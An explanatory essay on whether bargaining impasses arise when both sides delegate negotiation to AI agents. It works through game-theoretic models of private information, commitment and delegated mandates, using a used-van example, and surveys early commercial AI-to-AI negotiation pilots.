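# Do bargaining impasses arise when both sides delegate negotiation to AI agents?

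## What is a bargaining impasse, and how many would occur without delegation?

Two parties bargain over the terms of an exchange when no market price sets them. Both may prefer some deal to none, but they want different deals, and either can walk away. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse.

Many people bargain through somebody else, as when house sellers hire estate agents or firms send purchasing managers. Economists call the person or firm with the stake the principal. The delegate is whoever bargains on the principal's behalf. Delegates now include AI agents, which here means software that runs on a language model and makes and accepts offers without asking its principal each time. When both sides use one, a contract can exist before any human has seen an offer.

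Two AI agents negotiating with each other may miss deals that both principals would have wanted, but people who bargain for themselves miss such deals too. A count of the agents' missed deals therefore means little without an estimate of how many would be missed without delegation. Bargaining theory offers two baselines, one for parties who know everything about each other and one for parties who don't.

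### One sale

A seller will take no less than $9,000 for a used van because a dealer has offered that much. A buyer will pay no more than $10,000, the price of an equally good van across town. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they can accept without being worse off than with no deal. The range between them is the bargaining zone, and its width, $1,000, is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal. At a price of $9,300, the seller gains $300 and the buyer gains $700. A different price within the zone would change how they split the surplus but not its total. In an impasse, they make no deal and lose the whole $1,000 surplus.

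An impasse is wasteful only if a bargaining zone existed. If the van across town cost $8,500, the buyer would pay no more than that. The seller would still want at least $9,000, so no price would suit both, and walking away would be the right outcome.

This makes the most common statistic in the field, the agreement rate (the share of negotiations that end in a deal), hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 negotiations have a bargaining zone and the agreement rate is 60%. All 60 negotiations with a bargaining zone could have ended in deals, and the other 40 in impasse. But there could also have been 45 good deals, 15 wasteful impasses and 15 deals in which somebody accepted a loss.

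A deal can also lose value, through delay or bad terms. The van stands idle while the parties haggle. A buyer's delegate who agrees to $10,400 leaves the principal $400 worse off than an impasse would have. When a deal covers more than price, both sides can end up with less than they could have had. If delivery would cost the seller $50 and is worth $300 to the buyer, a contract that leaves it out wastes $250, however the parties split the rest.

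A principal controls a delegate through a mandate, the instructions and limits that the delegate works under. The obvious mandate for the buyer's delegate is "pay up to $10,000", but the buyer may authorise only $9,400 in the hope of a better price. This is a form of commitment, a step that penalises or rules out accepting less than a stated demand. Commitment can cause an impasse by itself, and both baselines below exclude it.

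### If both sides know everything, they agree at once

Suppose each party knows both reservation prices. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or rejects and makes the next proposal. There is no deadline, but a dollar received next round is worth only d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, is somewhat below 1.

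Rubinstein proved that only one division is possible in this game if neither player believes threats that the other would not want to carry out, such as a threat to hold out forever. The first proposer asks for (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the sum, where d₁ is the proposer's discount factor and d₂ is the responder's, and the responder accepts immediately. If both have the same discount factor d, the proposer's share is 1/(1 + d).

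Let x be the proposer's share. A responder who rejects becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore needs to offer only dx and keeps 1 − dx. Setting x = 1 − dx gives x = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9 and the seller opening, the seller takes $526 of the $1,000 surplus and the price is $9,526. The buyer gets the other $474, which is what $526 next round would be worth now.

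That shows the division is consistent. To show that no other division is, let M be the most that any equilibrium gives a proposer, and m the least. A responder accepts anything above dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. A responder also never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

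In this model, a player gets a larger share by being more patient. If the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's is 0.90, a seller who makes the first offer gets $690. For two equally patient players, the split approaches even as their discount factors approach 1 or as the rounds get very short. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount. In that version, a first proposer with the lower cost takes the whole surplus, while one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost per round.

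No one waits in any of these cases. Delay destroys surplus, and a proposer who offers the responder what waiting would be worth to them keeps the surplus that delay would have destroyed. The baseline for the van sale under full information is therefore zero impasses and zero delay.

In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during disagreement depend on what they do in the meantime, as when a union can strike or keep working during wage talks. Sufficiently patient players may then delay agreement even though both are rational and fully informed. This reason for delay doesn't apply to a one-off sale where nothing happens between offers.

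### If reservation prices are private, some impasses are unavoidable

Real bargainers rarely know each other's reservation prices. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit has good reason to ask for more than $9,000, and sometimes asks for more than the buyer will pay. One might hope to fix this with better rules, such as sealed bids or a neutral mediator who hears both sides in confidence.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a self-interested buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. These two amounts are the parties' reservation prices. The result holds when each party knows only its own reservation price, the two prices are statistically independent, and the ranges in which they might fall overlap. It also requires that either party may refuse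 to take part and that no outsider puts in money.

The revelation principle makes it feasible to prove a claim about every conceivable bargaining procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can replace the game with a mediator who asks each side for its reservation price, works out what that side would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. Neither side gains by lying, because the mediator already plays each side's best strategy on its behalf. So it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly, and to work out what must be given up to make honesty worthwhile for them.

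A buyer with a limit of $10,000 can pretend that it is $9,500, so a procedure that gets the buyer to be honest must leave the buyer at least as well off as pretending would. The seller needs the same kind of reward. If every worthwhile trade is to happen, the two rewards together exceed the surplus available to pay for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the shortfall for the case where the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

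The impossibility result fails without these conditions. If everyone knows that the seller's minimum is no more than $9,400 and the buyer's maximum is at least $9,600, a posted price of $9,500 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a less obvious exception, in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with even odds. A take-it-or-leave-it price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, even though the ranges overlap. But even a small chance of intermediate values brings the impossibility back. The cost and value must also be independent. Schottmüller (2023) points out in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that when they are correlated, a well-designed procedure can in principle get both sides to reveal their private information without paying them for it.

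*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, the parties lose at most half of the possible gains from trade because of private information.

### The standard case in numbers

Calculating the number of impasses requires specific bargaining rules. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied about the simplest ones. The buyer and seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

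Cost c and value v are again assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium where both sides use straight-line strategies, the seller asks ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔v + 1/12. If the seller raises the ask slightly, it gains half the increase in every deal that still goes through, but loses the deals in which the buyer's bid only just met the old ask. The seller's formula gives the ask at which these two effects cancel. The buyer faces the same trade-off when lowering the bid.

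The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least ¼. Pairs with a smaller positive surplus fail to trade, even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

In the van sale, suppose each side knows only that the other's reservation price is between $7,000 and $12,000. A quarter of that range is $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 surplus. The seller, with a floor of $9,000, asks $9,583, and the buyer, with a ceiling of $10,000, bids $9,417. The ask exceeds the bid by $166, so the sale fails and the whole surplus is lost, even though neither side made a mistake. If the range narrows to $8,000 to $11,000, the same seller asks $9,417, the same buyer bids $9,583, and the van sells for $9,500. The sale succeeds only because each side is less uncertain about the other's reservation price.

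Half of all possible pairs have a bargaining zone, but only 9/32 of all pairs (about 28%) trade, so 7 in every 16 bargaining zones end in a wasteful impasse. The loss in money is much smaller, because the pairs that fail to trade are those with the least to gain. Schottmüller gives expected gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or 84%. With the $5,000 range, the average surplus is about $600 in a missed deal and $2,500 in a completed one.

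The table compares this equilibrium with three alternatives for 1,000 random pairs, 500 of which have a bargaining zone. The posted price is fixed at the middle of the range. All trade must pass through the broker, who maximises his own profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that he allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ½.

| Arrangement | Deals | Wasteful impasses | Share of possible gains |
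| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both reservation prices known | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 281 | 219 | 84% |
| Posted price | 250 | 250 | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 125 | 375 | 50% |

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in this uniform case, 84% is the highest share of expected gains that any equilibrium of a voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game can achieve. The sealed-offer game also has other equilibria, and Schottmüller notes that their gains range down to zero.

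Bargainers can exceed the ceiling in two ways, both relevant to software delegates. The first is honesty. If both sides submitted their true reservation prices, all 500 worthwhile deals would happen. But the other side can exploit an honest bargainer. Against a buyer who always bids the true value, the seller's best ask in the van sale (with the wide range) is exactly $10,000, at which the deal goes through but the buyer gains nothing.

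The other is for the parties to know less. Schottmüller considers a buyer who learns only whether the value is above or below 1/3, and a seller who learns only whether the cost is above or below 2/3. If they trade at a fixed price of ½ whenever the value is in the higher range and the cost is in the lower one, they achieve 89% of the possible gains. Slightly finer information with suitable rules raises that to about 97%. In a few of these trades the cost exceeds the value, but the parties have less private information to guard, and the gains from the extra good trades outweigh the losses.

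The uniform case shows that private information alone can cause a substantial rate of wasteful impasse, even without delegates, stubbornness or errors. But these results don't predict how often people reach an impasse in practice, because real negotiators talk, make several offers, care about fairness and seldom compute equilibria.

### Where AI agents already bargain

Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt distinguish four roles for AI in a negotiation, according to MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*. AI can coach a negotiator, support a team, mediate between the parties, or bargain on somebody's behalf. It is a delegate only in the last role.

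The reasons for delegating negotiation to an AI agent are mostly the same as those for hiring a human agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list three in *The Coasean Singularity?*: the delegate's time is cheaper than the principal's, the delegate is better at the task, or the principal wants to stay anonymous. They expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already pay intermediaries, such as property and recruitment.

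So far the clearest commercial use of AI negotiators is in purchasing, with AI on one side. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts in volumes that no human team could handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In freight, Lanesurf uses AI to negotiate rates with carriers. The company says it handles thousands of loads a day for several brokerages (中财网, *AI货运经纪送出1.5万美元奖金 打电话谈判就能赚钱*, 2026). In August 2026 it opened a public phone line where callers could play the carrier and keep any money they won above the AI's internal target, up to a limit.

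Cases with AI on both sides are newer and smaller. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the AI company's employees in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then traded for them with no human sign-off. In the run whose deals people honored with real goods, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. More than 500 items were on offer, but dividing 186 by 500 doesn't give an agreement rate, because nobody knows how many of the unsold items had a willing buyer at a price the seller would have taken.

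Firms have begun to try the same thing. In June 2026 the Russian bank Sber presented GigaNetwork, a platform on which companies' AI agents find counterparties, run tenders and negotiate terms, while people set each agent's goals and the limits of its authority. In one pilot, the fertiliser maker PhosAgro bought electrical components, according to the bank's press office in Псковская Лента Новостей, *Сбер представил платформу для автономных сделок между ИИ-агентами компаний GigaNetwork* (2026). In November PhosAgro's agent bought 100 tons of reagent from the agent of an Indian company, Pharcos, for over 30 million rupees (about $320,000), as Chugueva reported in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (2026). That deal was a showcase at Sber's own conference. It shows that such a deal can happen, but not how many attempts fail.

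Without AI agents, some of these purchases would not be negotiated at all. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, says that large firms used to accept bills under $50,000 without a counter-offer because nobody had time to make one. Lio's agents now negotiate these purchases. Clients approve each move at first and later let the agents negotiate larger sums alone, Keil said in an interview that 鲍 reported in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. He considers even an imperfect agent almost free of risk, since it is better than not negotiating. That is true only if suppliers never walk away. A firm that pays bills without haggling has no impasses over price, so any deal its agent loses by haggling is a new loss, which has to be weighed against the discounts the agent wins.

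The baseline for judging AI delegation is human negotiators, who already miss some deals because neither side will reveal the worst terms it would accept. Delegation could reduce the number of impasses if agents make offers closer to their principals' limits than the principals themselves would. It could also increase the number if strict mandates leave two agents with no price that both may accept.

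## How can trying to commit first leave both sides without a deal?

Both baselines assume that each side stays free to accept any price that beats walking away. A bargainer who visibly gives up that freedom can get a better price, because the other side must then take the offer or lose the sale. If both sides give it up at the same time, they can fail to reach a deal even though each knows the other's reservation price.

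### A bargainer who cannot retreat

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how two people settle on a price when they know each other's limits. Whatever price they consider, at least one of them would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it, so the situation alone doesn't explain where they stop. Schelling argued that a bargainer can win by giving up the ability to concede.

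His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, which the seller would sell for $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

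The buyer gains by making himself worse off at every price above $16,000. This is what Schelling meant when he wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Schelling found the same tactic in wage talks, where union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 persuade their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure. The leaders can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less. A delegate with a strict spending limit can serve the same purpose. So can counter staff at a chain pizzeria who have no authority to haggle, an example gwillen gives on the forum LessWrong.

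Committing first works only if the other side learns of the commitment in time, believes it and has not made one too. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, so whoever says them first wins. If people there bargain by letter and the words bind the writer on signing, a buyer can promise to pay no more than $16,000 before learning that the seller has promised to take no less than $19,000. Neither can retreat, so there is no sale. Anyone about to sign has to consider how likely it is that the other side has already signed.

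### Two hard bargainers

The crossing letters resemble a game that the mathematician John Nash described in 1953. Two players each name a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly the surplus form an equilibrium, such as $500 each, or $900 and $100. There is also an equilibrium in which both players demand the whole surplus and get nothing, because neither can gain by asking for less while the other demands everything.

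A version with only two strategies is enough to calculate a failure rate. In the van sale, the seller will accept no less than $9,000, the buyer will pay no more than $10,000, and both know this. A soft bargainer makes no commitment, splits the $1,000 surplus evenly with another soft bargainer, and accepts a hard one's demand. A hard bargainer commits in advance to getting at least $700 of the surplus. A hard seller can't go below $9,700 and a hard buyer can't go above $9,300, so they can't agree on a price.

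| | Buyer is soft | Buyer is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller is soft | $500 each | Seller $300, buyer $700 |
| Seller is hard | Seller $700, buyer $300 | Nothing for either |

Each side earns more by being hard if the other is soft, and by being soft if the other is hard. Suppose each expects the other to be hard with probability p. Being soft then earns 300p + 500(1 − p) dollars on average, and being hard earns 700(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side is hard 40% of the time. Both are hard in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of negotiations, and these fail. Averaged over all negotiations, the two sides lose a combined $160 to these failures. Each side expects to gain $420, but would get $500 if they could trust each other to be soft.

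This can happen even if no one chooses a strategy at random. In a large population where 20% of bargainers are hard, a hard bargainer averages $560 and a soft one $460, so soft bargainers have reason to turn hard. If 60% are hard, a hard bargainer averages $280 and a soft one $380, so hard bargainers have reason to soften. The two strategies do equally well only when 40% are hard.

The failure rate rises quickly with the size of the hard demand. For a demand of D dollars, with D between 500 and 1,000, the same calculation gives p = (D − 500)/500.

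| Hard demand | Chance that each side is hard | Failure rate | Each side's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 | 20% | 4% | $480 |
| $700 | 40% | 16% | $420 |
| $800 | 60% | 36% | $320 |
| $900 | 80% | 64% | $180 |

A greedier demand may not put people off, even though it is no more likely to succeed, because it leaves less for a soft bargainer who meets a hard one. Someone who would get only $100 by giving way loses little by risking an impasse.

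The game also has two unequal equilibria, neither of which involves an impasse. In one, the seller is hard and the buyer is soft, so the seller gets $700 and the buyer gets $300, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In the other, the roles are reversed. To reach either equilibrium, the two sides need a shared understanding of who will give way, from custom or a difference in rank, for example. Two strangers in similar positions have no such understanding, so the symmetric case is the natural one for them.

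### Commitments that may not hold

Most commitments are less firm than the letters. The third party might release the buyer from the bet, or the union's members might accept $1.60 after all. Suppose an attempt to commit to $700 binds only with probability q, and a bargainer whose attempt fails acts softly. If q is 0.4 or less, both sides always make the attempt, because the other side is soft often enough to make it worthwhile. The negotiation fails when both attempts bind, which happens with probability q², or 4% of the time when q is 0.2 and 9% when q is 0.3. Above 0.4, bargainers make fewer attempts as the attempts become more reliable, so the failure rate stays at 16%. When q is 0.8, for instance, each side tries to commit only half the time.

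Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) studied commitments that a bargainer can revoke at an uncertain cost. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other's, and then decides whether to back down. If both stand firm, there is no deal. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that such disagreement is possible, and that it is a risk in every equilibrium when high costs of backing down are unlikely.

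The van sale gives a rough idea of why weak commitments make a risk of impasse unavoidable, if each side can also try to commit to exactly half. Suppose the buyer has attempted to commit to $500. A seller who also asks for $500 is certain to get it. A seller who asks for $700 gets it if only the seller's attempt binds, gets nothing if both bind, and gets $500 if the seller's own attempt fails. When each attempt binds with probability q = 0.1, asking for $700 earns $513 on average, which is more than the certain $500. At q = 0.5 it earns only $425. Asking for $700 is the better choice only when q is below 2/7, or about 29%.

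*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reports a similar pattern for larger groups whose members can declare the smallest share they will accept. If everyone has to agree, as both sides must in a sale, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

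Even a small cost of committing can undermine a firm demand for half. Suppose two sides are dividing $1,000. If the seller is going to commit to $500, the buyer will get the other $500 without committing, and so might as well save the cost. But a seller who expects an uncommitted buyer has no reason to stop at $500. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, analysed bargainers who can make irrevocable commitments at a low cost. In the two equilibria where nobody randomises, one side takes the whole surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the bargainers usually fail to agree. For example, if each side can either wait or pay $10 to commit to the full $1,000, each commits with probability 0.98 and 96% of negotiations fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship, in which one side has authority over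 the other.

In 2008 the same two economists let attempts to commit fail some of the time, and the lopsided agreements disappeared. If strategies that do worse whatever the other side does are repeatedly discarded, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to commit to the whole surplus, and the negotiation fails with probability q². For the van, 25% of negotiations fail if attempts bind half the time, and 81% fail if they bind nine times in ten. Unlike in the $700 game, the failure rate never levels off, because a bargainer earns nothing by giving way to someone who takes everything. At q = 0.9, a bargainer who waits while the other side tries for everything expects $50, which comes from the one time in ten that the other's attempt fails. Trying to commit as well raises that to $95, less the cost of committing.

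These very high failure rates depend on strong assumptions. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) points out that commitments in the 2008 model are irreversible and relatively cheap, and that bargainers can attempt them only before talks begin.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

If the parties can keep talking after their commitments clash, the contest can cause delay instead of a final breakdown. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and uncommitted bargainers can make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first.

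Bargainers may hold out even if they can't bind themselves. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assumed only that each side might be a stubborn type who always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A rational bargainer can imitate that type. Abreu and Gul showed that when offers can follow each other quickly, a bargainer who stops imitating it concedes to the other's demand almost at once. A rational bargainer therefore only has to decide when to give in.

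The rate at which each side gives in follows from the other side's costs and benefits of waiting. Suppose the seller demands a share a₁ of the surplus and the buyer demands a₂, and together these exceed 1. A buyer who concedes now gets 1 − a₁. Waiting one more day costs the buyer r₂(1 − a₁), where r₂ is the buyer's daily discount rate. But if the seller gives in that day, the buyer gets a₂ instead of 1 − a₁, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. Write λ₁ for the chance that the seller gives in on a given day. A buyer who is willing either to wait or to concede must find the cost and the expected gain equal, so

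λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the buyer's rate. If one side conceded any faster, the other would never concede, and if it conceded more slowly, the other would concede immediately.

Suppose both sides demand $700 of the $1,000, and each day's delay reduces the value of what they stand to get by 1%. Each then gives in at a rate of 0.01 × 0.3/0.4, or 0.75% a day, and half of all negotiations are still going after 46 days. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely they are to be truly stubborn. If each side started with a 10% chance of being stubborn, every rational bargainer has given in by day 307, and the 1% of negotiations in which both sides are stubborn never end in a deal. A rational bargainer's expected gain is worth $300, the same as from conceding on the first day. Faster talks don't increase that gain if the value of a deal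 falls proportionally faster. If it falls by 1% a minute, half of all negotiations are still going after 46 minutes, and the expected gain is still $300.

In this contest, the side that demands more is weaker. If the seller demands $700 and the buyer only $600, the seller must give in immediately with some probability to keep the two in balance. That probability is 44% if each side has a 10% chance of being stubborn, 68% if the chance is 1%, and 90% if it is one in 10,000. So a buyer who can choose a demand has a reason to moderate it. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as stubborn bargainers become rare, and that the split depends on patience, as in Rubinstein's model, when there are enough possible demands to choose from. These results are less reassuring where stubborn bargainers are common.

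Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. As Abreu and Gul had predicted, participants imitated them. Some instead opened with demands that gave the stubborn types what they wanted. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the model predicts.

### Moving first

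In most of these models, each side commits without knowing what the other has done. But in many real negotiations, one side clearly moves first. If the seller visibly commits to $700 before the buyer acts, the buyer's best reply is to take the remaining $300, and they make a deal.

Miettinen and Perea modified Rubinstein's game of alternating offers by letting both sides commit to a minimum share at the start of each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. These commitments lapse when the round ends, as they would if principals gave their delegates new limits each round. The side about to make an offer gains nothing by committing, because it can see the other side's commitment and offer exactly that share. The two sides agree immediately, but the advantage shifts to the side that responds. With a discount factor of 0.9, a van seller who makes the first offer gets about $474 instead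 of $526. Miettinen and Perea add that waste would return if the commitments carried over into later rounds.

Committing first doesn't help if the other side doesn't find out before making its own commitment. If a buyer fixes a limit on Monday and the seller fixes one on Tuesday without knowing about the buyer's, the order makes no difference. Schelling noted that a bargainer who can't receive messages may even have an advantage, since nobody else's commitment can deter that bargainer from making one.

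### Backing down

A bargainer who has demanded too much can often back down and accept the embarrassment or expense. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, modelled this as a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. In his model, an extreme demand can strengthen the other side's commitment.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing a $1,000 surplus, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Backing down costs a dollar for every dollar conceded. The buyer has demanded $500. If the seller demands $700, the demands exceed the surplus by $200. By backing down, the buyer would get $300 and pay a $200 penalty, which leaves $100. Both sides would rather back down than have no deal, so either might back down. If the seller demands $800 instead, the buyer would get $200 by backing down and pay a $300 penalty, so the buyer is better off standing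 firm. The seller knows this and backs down, accepting $500 and paying a $300 penalty, which leaves $200.

In every equilibrium that Dutta considered, the bargainers agree and divide the whole surplus, though sometimes after a delay. They agree at once if they never follow a plan that both would prefer to renegotiate, an assumption he considers suitable for people who know each other well. This is a serious objection to treating every clash of demands as a final impasse. But the result requires each side to know how much the other would lose by retreating. Crawford's bargainers don't know this, so they may stand firm against somebody who would lose too much by retreating. In his 2011 paper, Dutta made both sides' losses from retreating public as soon as the demands clashed, and in several cases the disagreement disappeared.

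Schelling was less confident that people can undo a commitment once it has failed. Both sides want a way out, but each way out leads to a different price, so they have something new to disagree about. Backing down also weakens a bargainer's position in later negotiations if they have staked their reputation on standing firm.

### Committing to half

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 participants bargain in pairs over €12. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither player could commit beforehand. In another, the responder could commit irrevocably to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. In a third, both players could make such commitments at the same time. Each participant played 16 rounds, always against someone new.

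On standard assumptions about self-interest, the responder should have committed to €10 and the proposer shouldn't have committed at all. No responder committed to €10. When both sides could commit, nearly all of them eventually committed to €5 or €6, and impasses almost vanished. By the last round, these pairs were about 26 percentage points more likely to agree than pairs who couldn't commit. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this to reciprocity and to a preference for giving both players equal opportunities. The higher agreement rate is strong evidence against the idea that irrevocable commitments on both sides must end in deadlock.

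Other models also produce an even split. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), bargainers choose how tough to be. Being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown, and the only equilibrium is an even split. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995) examines which strategies survive when successful ones spread through a population. When the size of the surplus is certain, the winning strategy is to accept half or more and reject anything less. When the size is uncertain, more flexible strategies also survive, greedy ones exploit them, and some negotiations end in conflict.

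Chlaß and Miettinen's participants all knew that there were €12 to divide, so they knew that half was €6. When reservation prices are private, the two sides may disagree about what half is. The van's buyer, who would pay up to $10,000, might claim a limit of $9,600, making the halfway price $9,300. The seller, who would take as little as $9,000, might claim a minimum of $9,400, making the halfway price $9,700. If each then commits to the price they have presented as fair, they are as far apart as the two hard bargainers.

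## Does an AI delegate make a commitment credible?

Schelling thought that a delegate could make a stated limit binding. In one of his examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house. The board can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this. The agent can't raise the offer, so the seller either accepts $16,000 or keeps the house.

The tactic works only if the seller knows what the board decided, believes that the agent will obey, and expects nobody to change the decision in time. Giving an AI agent a price limit in its instructions resembles this arrangement, except that the other side usually can't see the instructions and the principal can usually rewrite them at any moment.

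### A floor that the buyer can see

In the van sale, any price from $9,000 to $10,000 suits both sides. Suppose the seller tells a delegate to accept no less than $9,700, and the buyer then makes one final offer. A buyer who has seen this floor and believes the delegate will keep to it offers exactly $9,700, and the van sells.

Visible mandates on both sides can also produce a deal. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which players hire delegates under contracts that everyone knows. It proves that every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the van sale, every price from $9,000 to $10,000 is Pareto-optimal.

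Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, explain that this result relies on "target contracts", under which a delegate earns nothing unless the deal meets a set target. If the seller's delegate earns a fee only at $9,600 or more, and the buyer's delegate only at $9,600 or less, both delegates want a deal at $9,600. The theorem applies equally to $9,100 and $9,900, so it doesn't predict a price. It also assumes that nobody renegotiates the contracts and that the delegates have no hidden interests.

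### A floor that the buyer can't see

Suppose the buyer can't see the floor and offers $9,500, as they would to an uncommitted seller. A delegate with a floor of $9,700 refuses, and the two sides lose the whole $1,000 surplus. A delegate with a floor of $9,000 accepts, and the seller gains $500. The buyer makes the same offer either way, so the hidden floor can only cost the seller money. The seller profits from the $9,700 floor only if the buyer has more than a 5/7 chance, or about 71%, of seeing it.

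Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts can't commit a principal if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and delegate and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, a secret contract may still commit the principal.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, described other situations in which secret delegation benefits the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate instructions or incentives, whether the parties deal repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

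In the van sale, the seller's instruction to its agent could affect the outcome even if the buyer can't see it. If the buyer expects a floor of $9,700 and so offers $9,700, the seller loses nothing by having set that floor, and the expectation is self-fulfilling. But an expected floor of $9,100 would be self-fulfilling too, and strangers have little basis for knowing which to expect. If the buyer expects $9,100 and the seller has set $9,700, there is no sale. The high floor is also hard to sustain, because a seller who sees any chance of a lower offer does better to authorise a lower price.

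### A floor that the seller can change

Suppose the buyer sees the $9,700 floor and offers $9,500 anyway. The delegate phones the seller, who can lower the floor and gain $500 or keep it and gain nothing. If the call is free, the seller lowers the floor. The buyer can predict this, so the floor has no effect even though it is visible.

Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, analysed a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate the mandate. They showed that part of the commitment survives because renegotiating takes time. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating. The gain is smaller in markets where people can search for other trading partners more efficiently.

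Schelling saw a similar weakness in his example of a house buyer who makes a bet with a third party. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The commitment survives only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason to refuse.

Reputation can provide such a reason. Cai and Cont point out that a seller whose delegate deals with many customers can credibly refuse to renegotiate, because a concession to one would show the others that the seller's minimum price is negotiable.

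### Floors that work and still block deals

A price floor can cause impasses even if the buyer can see it and the seller can't change it, because the seller has to set it before knowing what the buyer would pay. In Cai and Cont's model, a seller writes a public contract for a delegate, who then meets a buyer, learns the most the buyer would pay, and bargains. The floor raises the price whenever the buyer is willing to pay at least that much. Otherwise, the sale fails, even though the delegate and the buyer both know that a deal would create a gain.

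A simplified version shows why a seller would accept this. Suppose the seller needs $9,000 and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $9,000 and $10,000. Without a floor, the delegate and the buyer split the difference, which earns the seller $250 on average. With a floor, assume that they settle halfway between the floor and the buyer's limit. A floor set f dollars above $9,000 then earns the seller an average of

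(1,000,000 + 2,000f − 3f²)/4,000 dollars.

The seller's average gain is highest when f is $333. It rises to $333, while the buyer's falls from $250 to $111. A third of the sales fail, even though every one of them would have benefited both sides. These failures destroy only 11% of the possible surplus because they involve the buyers with the least to gain.

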